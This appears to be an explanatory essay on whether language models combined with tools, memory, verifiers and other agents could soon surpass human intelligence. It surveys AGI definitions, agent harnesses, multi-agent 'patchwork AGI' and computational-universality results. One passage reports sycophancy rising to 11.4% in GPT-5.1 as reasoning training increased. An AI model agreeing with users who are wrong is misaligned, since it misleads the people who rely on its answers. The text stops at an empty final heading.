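# Whether language models combined with other technologies could soon surpass human intelligence

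## What is added to a language model, and what would count as surpassing human intelligence?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then train further to follow instructions and to reason. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are all built on LLMs. Few people now use an LLM by itself. Developers connect it to search engines, code interpreters, stores of notes, programs that check proofs, cameras, robots and other models. The model and everything it works with form a combined system. Some researchers argue that combined systems could surpass human intelligence soon, meaning by about 2030, even if no language model could do so alone. Sceptics think that the additions do not fix the model's main weaknesses. Judging between these views requires knowing what the model does, what the additions do, and what counts as surpassing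 human intelligence.

### How a language model produces text

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. The probability of token t given the tokens before it is written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these terms. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the tokens that came next in the text receive higher probabilities.

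People disagree about why predicting the next word should produce anything like intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that it is a special task because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, challenges this view by noting that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, so in humans language is separate from other kinds of thought. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate linguistic and reasoning abilities so cleanly.

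After the initial training on text, developers add reasoning training, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights so that the kinds of text that led to right answers become more likely. Models trained this way produce long stretches of working before they answer, in which they try an approach, drop it and try another. Each token becomes input for the next, so the working serves as scratch paper, and a developer can use more computation on a hard problem by allowing more working ("test-time compute"). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists reinforcement learning and test-time compute among four drivers of recent progress, along with the initial training on text and the software around the model. He predicted in March 2025 that all four would keep working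 through 2028, and in October 2026 he judged that so far they had.

A model trained like this still has gaps when it runs alone. It has no information about anything after the date its training data end. It can make mistakes in long multiplication that a pocket calculator would not. Its weights do not change in use, so it does not retain earlier conversations unless something puts their text back into its context window, which is the text it can take in at once. A text-only model has no senses and cannot move physical objects just by producing text.

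Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in an April interview that researchers still had to solve continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). These problems are deeper than a lack of current information, which a search engine clearly fixes. It is much less clear whether any added technology can make a language model reason consistently, and a good part of the disagreement about combined systems is about this question.

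### The additions

*Language model cognitive architecture*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes the language model as a "cognitive engine" that does much of the cognitive work while other components fill its gaps. Tools are the simplest of these components. A developer describes a tool in the model's input, the model writes a request in an agreed format, outside software carries it out, and the result is added to the input as text. A code interpreter can supply exact arithmetic, and a search engine can supply news from after the end of training. Some tools also change things, such as by editing a file, sending a message or placing an order.

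A memory store keeps text outside the model. In a common design, software turns each note into a vector, a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings have similar vectors. When a request arrives, the software finds the notes closest to it in meaning and copies them into the context window. The model's weights don't change, so this is more like consulting a diary than learning a skill. The LessWrong entry described vector-based stores as "quite limited", but it was last edited in September 2024, and developers have reworked these designs since.

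A verifier is a procedure that decides whether a proposed answer is correct, such as a set of tests for a computer program or a proof assistant like Lean, which checks every logical step of a formally written proof. A system with a verifier can search, which means producing many candidate answers and keeping one that passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in fifty tries (p = 0.02) has about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 tries, and a perfect verifier will identify the correct answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and for many tasks, such as writing a business strategy or a diplomatic letter, nobody has a verifier that is close to perfect.

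Multimodal models turn pieces of an image or a sound into vectors that the network processes alongside its text tokens. To control a robot, some models produce motor commands directly, while others choose a step, such as picking up a cup, and a separate controller carries out the movement.

Finally, a language model can call other models. These may be specialists, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, or other copies of the same language model that do part of the task or check a draft for errors.

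### One agent loop, step by step

The software that ties these parts together is called the harness, or scaffold. It runs the model in a loop, passes it information and carries out the actions it requests. A model in a harness that pursues a goal over many steps is an agent. One example is OpenAI's Codex CLI, which runs on the user's machine and writes and changes code (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). According to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026), it assembles context, queries the model, executes tools, and repeats these steps until the task is done.

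Suppose a user has a file with three invoices in dollars and wants the total in euros at today's rate, saved in a note.

1. The harness assembles the context: its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. It sends all of this to the model.
2. The model produces a request to open the file. The harness opens it and adds the contents ($120.50, $89.99 and $310.00) to the context.
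3. The harness runs the model again on the longer text. This time the model produces a search for the exchange rate, and the harness adds the result, say 0.90 euros to the dollar.
4. The model produces a line of code that adds the three sums and multiplies by 0.90. The interpreter returns 468.441.
5. The model requests a new note containing "€468.44", and the harness saves it.
6. The model produces an ordinary reply with no tool request in it. The harness takes that as the end of the task and shows the reply to the user.

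On its own, the model could not have read the file, looked up the current rate, guaranteed the arithmetic or saved the result. Even with the loop, it still needs judgement. If it had taken the rate from an outdated web page, the interpreter would have done the arithmetic correctly and returned the wrong total. The context also grows with every pass, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the harness therefore needs strategies for managing it. This hardly matters in a six-step task, but over several hundred steps the choice of what to keep in the context can decide the outcome.

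### The ability of a model and the ability of a system

It makes no difference to the user whether the model or the system converted the invoices, but it matters a good deal for a claim about surpassing human intelligence, because the same model can succeed in one harness and fail in another.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may not be cleanly separable, and a score for the bare model would not represent what people actually use. They add that the human brain, too, consists of connected modules. They acknowledge that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also invalidate a test. A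 test of memory for historical events, for example, does not measure memory if the system can look the events up online.

At a minimum, they propose giving the human participants the same tools. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) had left open in *Levels of AGI* whether to do so, and suggested that the answer may depend on the task. A language model with a search engine easily beats an unaided person at recalling facts, but this shows little about whether it surpasses human intelligence. A fair comparison is with a skilled person who has a computer, an internet connection and time.

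People can also be part of the system. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a survey of results from November 2026, reports that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. When a mathematician and a model solve a problem together, the result is weaker evidence of what the machine parts can do alone than of what the pair can do, and the claim that combined systems will surpass human intelligence is about the machine parts.

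### Where the bar stands

The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, but definitions otherwise vary widely. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term, set out a scale in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things that people can typically do, and he gives it even odds by 2028. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence goes well beyond that range, but Legg says every definition of it he has tried has had significant problems.

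Legg proposes a test for minimal AGI. Examiners would first give the system a large set of tasks for which they know typical human performance, and a single failure would disqualify it. A team with full access to the system's internals would then spend a month or more looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the team found none, Legg would for practical purposes accept the system as AGI.

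Hassabis sets a higher standard. At Davos in January 2026, he defined AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He meant the best humans, so the system would have to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and match the physical intelligence of elite athletes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims for language models, shares this definition. He prefers Hassabis's Davos estimate that AGI is five to ten years away to the shorter one Hassabis gave some months later.

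OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." METR's *AGI*, a brief from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also lists definitions based on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. METR itself uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. Economic standards are easier to observe than cognitive ones, but they depend on adoption as well as ability. Morris and colleagues point out that legal or social barriers might prevent a system from doing valuable work it is capable of.

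Unlike the other definitions, Morris and colleagues' separates breadth, the range of tasks a system can handle, from performance, how well it does those tasks compared with people. Their table divides systems into narrow and general and lists five levels of AI performance.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example (2023) | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
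| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The placements are three years old, but the scheme remains in use. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and physical tasks are not required. The authors do not specify what percentage counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high but below 100. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general, and propose five. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) remarks that the framework offers no single threshold and no set procedure for changing its levels or benchmarks.

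The goal in dispute is superhuman general intelligence, the bottom right of that table, where a system outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most definitions of AGI require less, and a system could meet them without surpassing the best people at anything.

A system could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Legg's, although Morris and colleagues' placement of Legg's at "Competent" and OpenAI's at "Virtuoso" suggests otherwise. For example, a combined system might outperform professionals at most paid desk work, with no supervision, but miscount the lines that meet at a point in a diagram, a weakness of AI systems that Legg mentioned in the podcast. It would meet OpenAI's definition, provided that "most economically valuable work" can leave out manual labour. It would not meet Legg's, because people can typically count lines and one failure is enough to disqualify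 a system. A system that matched the typical adult at every cognitive task but excelled at none would be a minimal AGI under Legg's definition but would not meet the one in OpenAI's charter.

A similar confusion arose in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car could yet drive itself under all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot came close to an eight-year-old. Musk's conclusion does not follow under Morris and colleagues' scheme, where a single proof, however hard, is evidence only of narrow ability.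 Nor does it follow under Hassabis's definition, which requires a system to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just solve one. But LeCun's examples are directly relevant only under a definition that includes physical skill, as Hassabis's does. Under a purely cognitive definition, they matter if some cognitive tasks require knowledge that a system can gain only by acting in the physical world, a possibility that Morris and colleagues allow.

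## What is the argument that these combinations will soon surpass human intelligence?

The argument that combined systems will soon surpass people draws on six premises, not on a single achievement such as a proof. Its supporters rarely state it in full, and they disagree about parts of it, but their versions share these premises.

1. Language models already have broad knowledge and a good deal of reasoning ability. Comparing today's systems with the definitions of general intelligence tests this.
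2. Researchers can list what the models still lack. Failures that nobody had put on a list would count against this, and the physical world is a likely place to find them.
3. An added component or further training can supply each missing ability. The evidence comes from tools and harnesses, from proof checkers in mathematics, from vision, robots and world models (learned models that predict how an environment will change), and from attempts to use stored memories in place of learning.
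4. The parts strengthen one another, so that the whole can do more than the parts would suggest. Experiments that compare groups of agents with single agents test this most directly.
5. Money and effort will make all this quick. Much depends on whether AI systems can speed up their own improvement, and forecasts show how far informed people expect it.
6. A system with human breadth would surpass humans, because it could work faster than a person, run as thousands of copies and draw on more knowledge than anyone can hold. Groups of agents test the value of copies, and automated AI research tests the value of speed.

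Under a purely cognitive definition of intelligence, the argument could still hold even if these systems couldn't cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Falling short of humans in judgement would weaken the argument more, because nearly every task needs judgement.

### Building faculties around a language model

The claim that models already have much of what is needed gained support in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They tried an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, and judged that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of an AGI. They acknowledged that many of the trials were informal. They also listed what GPT-4 lacked, including planning, long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, and found that it could get around some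 of its weaknesses by using a search engine or a calculator.

A few weeks later Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, argued that developers could add much of the rest from outside the model. He compared a bare language model to a person with excellent automatic language skills but no goals, no memory of past events and no senses. Psychologists had studied each of these missing faculties for decades, and programmers had just begun to build crude versions of them.

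Herd wanted to give language models executive function, the ability to direct one's own thinking. This meant making extra calls to the model, one to split a goal into smaller goals, another to judge whether a step had worked, and perhaps another to check whether recent steps looked repetitive. A searchable store of notes served as episodic memory. The model could call specialist networks to interpret images and sounds, and other programs to take actions. Herd also wanted the system to pause before an important decision, predict the results of several options and compare them, which he thought a language model alone could not do.

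Herd expected these faculties to improve one another, as they do in people. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. An extra call to the model can identify what went wrong. If the problem was the order form, the system can search its memory for orders on similar websites. If it never found the product, it can search for times when a hairbrush was called something else. Better executive function therefore makes memory more useful by directing the search, and better memory gives executive function more information to use. Herd also thought that progress would be fast because writing this kind of software costs far less than training a large model, so individuals and small companies could contribute.

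He called much of this speculative and optimistic. Repeated calls to a large model were slow and expensive. He expected some of the additions to fail for unforeseen reasons, and he doubted that they would bring the models of 2023 to human level.

### AutoGPT and the debate over generality

The first public tests of the idea went badly. AutoGPT, released in spring 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop with web search, stored notes and a goal set by the user. BabyAGI kept a list of tasks, had the model carry them out one at a time, and added new ones as it went. Both caused great excitement, but AutoGPT often repeated steps or got sidetracked, and it accomplished little of practical use. A year later many start-ups were building on the same idea, mostly with disappointing results.

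Sceptics took this as evidence that language models could not reason in general, because if they could, a loop and a memory should have been enough to make a competent agent. They could also point to a set of simple puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35% of them, while 78% of human participants succeeded. When researchers disguised the puzzles by renaming the actions, the models' scores fell almost to zero, although the disguised versions would have confused many people too. François Chollet, who created a set of visual puzzles called ARC, held that language models match problems to patterns in their training data and cannot solve truly new ones. If he was right, human-level AI needed at least one more breakthrough that a harness could not supply.

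Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two AI researchers, suggested a less discouraging explanation, that the agents were simply unreliable. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 15-step task with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. At 99.5% per step, the probability is about 93%. If so, a moderate improvement in the model would make agents that had seemed useless start to work.

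Later results fit the second explanation much better. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) estimates this horizon, mostly for software tasks, at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Scores on the ARC puzzles also rose. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) gave the best score as 43% in July 2024, against a human average of 84%. Two years later, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version of the puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

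So the sceptics were wrong to infer a lasting limit from AutoGPT's failure, at least for tasks like these. Early enthusiasts were also wrong, because adding loops and note stores did not make GPT-4 a good agent. Harnesses have since improved and produce measurable gains of their own, but the models inside them have also changed, especially through reasoning training. This history supports the premise that developers can close gaps by adding components or training models further, but it gives much less support to the idea that adding components is enough by itself.

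### "Unhobbling" and the 2027 date

In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first essay in the Situational Awareness series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He based this on three trends. Developers were using about three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms were making each unit of computation about three times as effective each year. His best guess was that these two trends together would multiply effective computing power by 100,000 in the four years after GPT-4. The third trend was "unhobbling", which meant fixing obvious limitations that kept models from using abilities they already had.

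In 2024, language models had no lasting memory, could barely use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, could not work independently on a problem for a week, and had almost no information about the user's company. Aschenbrenner thought that three changes would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague. Developers would have to give the model the background that a new employee picks up in the first month, let it operate a computer as a person does, and teach it to use far more text for thinking. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of human thought, and several million to months.

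He tried to estimate the value of extra thinking from experiments with the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play made up for 10 times less in training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking might be worth about 1,000 times more training. That assumption is very uncertain, because Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, while many real tasks have neither. More time to think also helps less when a model cannot tell good ideas from bad ones.

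Much of the list has since come true. Agents now operate computers, reason at length before answering and work for hours on software. Memory is the clear exception, as Hassabis acknowledged in April 2026. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that progress might stall if training data ran out, and that unhobbling might produce nothing better than expert chatbots. He also expected robotics to take longer, so the AGI he predicted would do cognitive jobs that people can do remotely.

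### The language model as one part of a larger design

Herd and Aschenbrenner both put the language model at the centre. Ben Goertzel, who has led an annual AGI conference since 2006, thinks this is a mistake. In *Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he said that a language model with additions would not reach human-level AGI, but that a different system might get there faster if it included a language model.

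Goertzel wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026) that such a system needs a structured, persistent memory that records where its contents came from, and a reasoning engine that works directly with symbols and quantities. It also needs a model of itself and a way to divide its computing power among goals. He thinks its language models should learn while acting from the start, instead of learning to predict text and having agency added later. His own framework, Hyperon, stores knowledge as a network of linked items that logical, neural and evolutionary programs can all work on. He wrote that human-level AGI could emerge within 12 to 18 months, though it could easily take 36 to 48. He was recruiting partners and investors for a new organisation at the time, and he gave no test results showing that Hyperon is close to human-level AGI.

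Coding agents already do, indirectly, some of what Goertzel asks for. They have no built-in reasoning engine, but they write a program for each step, run it and inspect the result. The practical disagreement between Goertzel and the people who expect language models with harnesses to be enough is over whether this is an adequate substitute.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) takes a position in between. It accepts the language model as the foundation but says the missing part is a control layer that ties the model's output to constraints, checks it, tracks progress and decides when to answer, revise or refuse. One of its findings fits poorly with the premise that the parts strengthen one another. As OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models harder on reasoning, their sycophancy, or tendency to agree with users who are wrong, rose, reaching 11.4% for GPT-5.1.

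### Patchwork AGI

Perhaps nobody needs to design the whole system. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. It builds on Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services than from one agent.

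They illustrate it with a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find market news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income from the filings, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the coordinator writes the summary. They say the group can do financial analysis even though no member can do it alone. But a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could produce the same report, which makes the example less impressive. Tasks where the specialists differ in skill, and not just in the tools they may use, would be stronger examples.

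The economic part of the argument is more persuasive. Businesses often choose a cheap model that is good enough over the best one, which creates demand for specialized models and for software that sends each task to the right model. Shared communication standards let agents from different developers find and hire each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect the speed of this development to depend on the cost of deploying agents as well as on what the agents can do. A network might gain general ability gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. People might not notice, since most tests examine one system at a time. Humans might also do some of the narrow or physical jobs, in which case Tomašev and colleagues would call the result a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense.

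Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a mathematical argument for specialists. A single model trained on conflicting tasks settles on a compromise that is best for none of them. A system of K specialists avoids the compromise, and each specialist has a simpler problem to learn. Suppose that the inputs as a whole vary in D independent ways, but that no single task involves more than d of them. With N training examples, and ignoring constants, the error of the specialists divided by the error of the single model is roughly

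K × N^(1/D − 1/d).

For ten tasks with D = 20 and d = 4, the specialists' error is about 0.63 times the single model's when there are a million examples. With 10,000 examples it is about 1.6 times as large, because the specialists have to share the data. The formula also assumes that the tasks divide cleanly and that the system almost never sends a task to the wrong specialist. It doesn't account for the single model learning the simpler structure by itself, although large networks seem to do this at least in part. The result shows that specialists can do better under favourable conditions, but not that they will be the route to AGI.

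In two other theoretical papers, the gains depend on how the agents are organised. In the model in *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), better communication can lead a group to divide labour usefully without any change in the individual agents, so tests of individual agents would not detect the change. But crude agents can sustain only a few roles, such as coder and reviewer. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "mosaic intelligence" for a team whose combined skills exceed those of any member. It also reports that OpenAI researchers had difficulty with thousands of agents working in parallel on open mathematical problems, because the agents tended to settle into working separately during training instead of dividing up the job.

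### Does the conclusion follow?

The lists of missing abilities overlap only partly. Herd's came from the psychology of the human mind, Aschenbrenner's from the frustrations of using GPT-4, and Goertzel's from decades of work on a rival design. Memory appears on all of them. Some items have dropped off since 2023, and others have taken their place. We would expect this if people find weaknesses by watching systems fail, because some weaknesses show only after earlier ones are gone. For example, when an agent broke down after ten steps, nobody could see how well it would choose what to keep in its context after several hundred. A complete list would need a theory of what general intelligence requires, and nobody has one that most researchers accept.

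Even a complete list might not be enough. Kannegieter objects that access to tools does not enable a model to choose the right tool, use it at the right time or judge whether the result is reliable, and that these choices require general intelligence. He makes the same point about step-by-step reasoning, which helps only if the model picks the right steps.

Some of his supporting evidence is now out of date. Besides the ARC scores, he cited GPT-4's failures at arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits, which a code interpreter avoids. The objection about judgement remains stronger, but it is not decisive, because developers can use reinforcement learning to train models to choose tools well. That works best where a program can recognise a right answer, and Kannegieter points out that most tasks, unlike Go, lack a clear measure of success. Much expert knowledge is also missing from the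 training data, because experts often never write it down and sometimes could not. The argument that these combinations will soon surpass human intelligence therefore depends heavily on whether models can apply judgement learned from checkable problems to other tasks.

Supporters often answer such objections by pointing to past ones that failed. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the old objection that language models could think only in a single pass. Reasoning training has since changed that. The page does not claim that language models will reach superintelligence, and it says another approach may get there first.

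Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, argues that no known law limits language models in the way that physics prevents anyone from reaching the moon with taller towers or better balloons. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote it, had once dismissed language models as toys. People have proposed many limits, such as that models could never reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead, and models have passed many of them. He asks anyone who believes in a limit to name it in advance and to agree to change their mind if a model passes it.

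Carlini still expects some fundamental obstacle, though he admits he has no idea what it will be. Anyone who claims that a machine will do everything people can do has to give reasons, and the absence of a proof that it is impossible is not one. He would not have been surprised by either models that beat experts at most valuable cognitive work within three to five years or five years of ordinary improvement.

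His main example of a trend that stopped is American space exploration, which lost its funding rather than reaching a technical limit. Spending on space rose about fortyfold as a share of the federal budget in the seven years after NASA's founding in 1958, and it put people on the moon. Funding then fell, and nobody went back for half a century. The premise that investment will make progress quick could fail in the same way if investors lose patience before they see returns.

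The argument needs separate reasons to expect a system with human breadth to become superhuman. Knowledge of every field gives a system an advantage over any one specialist, and a faster system can make more attempts. Aschenbrenner expects millions of automated researchers to do ten years of work on algorithms in a year or less. Tomašev and colleagues add that software agents can exchange information faster than people, and that copies of one model are less likely to work at cross-purposes. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and may all miss the unusual idea that a problem requires. Extra copies help most when a problem can be split into parts and something outside the group can check the answers.

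## What do tools and surrounding software add to a model?

Only experiments can show how often a model has the judgement to use its tools well. But it can be proved mathematically that some tasks are impossible for a language model alone, even with ideal weights, and become possible with additions. The simplest addition that helps is somewhere to write.

### What writing and memory add in theory

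Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer processes all the tokens at once but can build only on the results of earlier layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the network can carry out in one pass, however long the problem is.

Suppose someone puts five different cups in a row and swaps pairs of them many times. The obvious way to find the final order is to follow each swap in turn. A transformer that must answer in one pass has the same number of layers for ten thousand swaps as for ten. Beyond some number of swaps, no choice of weights would make it right every time, assuming a conjecture that most theorists accept. One pass can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits can compute with a fixed depth and a width that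 grows with the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a research overview, reports that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps put them in this class.

If the transformer is allowed to write down the order of the cups after each swap, the problem becomes easy, because each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how much it writes for an input of n tokens.

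| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only functions in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known practical example |
| Proportional to n | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The main step in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof is to show that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Each token records one step, and the transformer uses the earlier tokens to find what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. The proof assumes a slightly idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that the number of steps in the last row of the table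 would probably take too much computation for a large model in practice.

A language model has a limited context window, so it eventually runs out of room to write. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed this limit by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory. In each cycle, simple software fetched a prompt from the memory, filled in stored values, ran the model and saved its output, including the name of the next prompt. Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each of the 15 states of a small universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. He tested the model on all 29 situations that can arise in this machine, and it produced the right output every time. With unlimited memory, the combination could therefore carry out any computation that any computer can.

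Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, later did without the separate memory software. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro read from the front of a long text and add its output to the end, so the text served as memory. With one fixed prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system.

These results counter the claim that some computable tasks must be beyond a language model whatever we connect it to, but they are weak evidence of intelligence. The Turing machine that Schuurmans imitated is universal without any language model, and nobody thinks that a machine with 15 states and two symbols is intelligent. In his experiment, a person wrote the program and the model executed it. Some models failed even at this, and the one that succeeded could not reliably follow instructions like "if this, do that, otherwise do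 something else", so he had to reword them. Universality means that a program exists for any task a computer could do, not that the system will find that program.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A 2025 dispute about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle showed how easily people can confuse finding a program with carrying it out. The puzzle has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

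To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, then moves the n − 1 discs back onto it. If T(n) is the number of moves, T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255, and fifteen take 32,767.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and asked for every move. The models did well with few discs, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero with about eight or more. They also began to write less working as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, although they had plenty of room left. When the prompt included the solution method, the models still failed at about the same point. The Apple researchers concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general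 reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a solution for 13 discs would exceed the 64,000-token limit. Some models had also written that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer from getting too long. In another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, the versions with six or more pairs had no solution, but the researchers still counted the models' answers as failures.

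Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They succeeded nearly every time, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a small number of trials. The models wrote in the language Lua, but in Python the whole program is five lines:

```
def move(n, start, spare, end):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, end, spare)
        print(start, "to", end)
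        move(n - 1, spare, start, end)
```

Listing the moves for a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle would take a model over 300,000 tokens, and it could make a mistake at any of them. A program that generates the moves is the same length for any number of discs, and an interpreter runs it without error.

Lawsen is right about the impossible puzzles and about the program, but the token limit does not explain the original failures. Listing the moves for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they stopped too soon. Ordinary slips probably also contributed, since a model that makes uncorrected errors on 1% of moves has only about an 8% chance of completing all 255. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the models had particular trouble when they had to produce the full solution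 in one pass. So the experiment does show that the models are weak at carrying out long procedures, but an interpreter removes that weakness.

Success in writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is limited evidence, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and a model that has seen the solution many times can write it without working anything out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves on a ten-disc tower, but only about four on the river puzzle with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web. A short search program would solve the three-pair puzzle, but the model would have to identify the need for one. A better test of what tools and harnesses add would use problems whose solutions are not in any textbook.

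### Measuring the gain

In 2023, researchers mostly thought of progress in terms of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it as a common unit for comparing additions. The compute-equivalent gain of an addition is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If S(C) is the score of a bare model trained with compute C, and S⁺(C) is its score with the addition, the gain g satisfies

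S(g × C) = S⁺(C).

Suppose a search tool raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 50%, and the model would need eight times as much training compute to reach 50% without the tool. The tool's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 8.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and training on generated data. Most of these additions improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

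The gain depends heavily on the test. A calculator improves a model's long multiplication as much as an enormous amount of extra training would, but it doesn't help the model write a sonnet. Calculating the gain also requires a reliable curve of score against compute, so it can't be done when every model scores zero without tools or other added software. A more direct method is to keep the model the same, change the harness and compare the scores. The clearest recent comparisons come from a set of games called ARC-AGI-3.

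### GPT-6 Astra and the unexplained games

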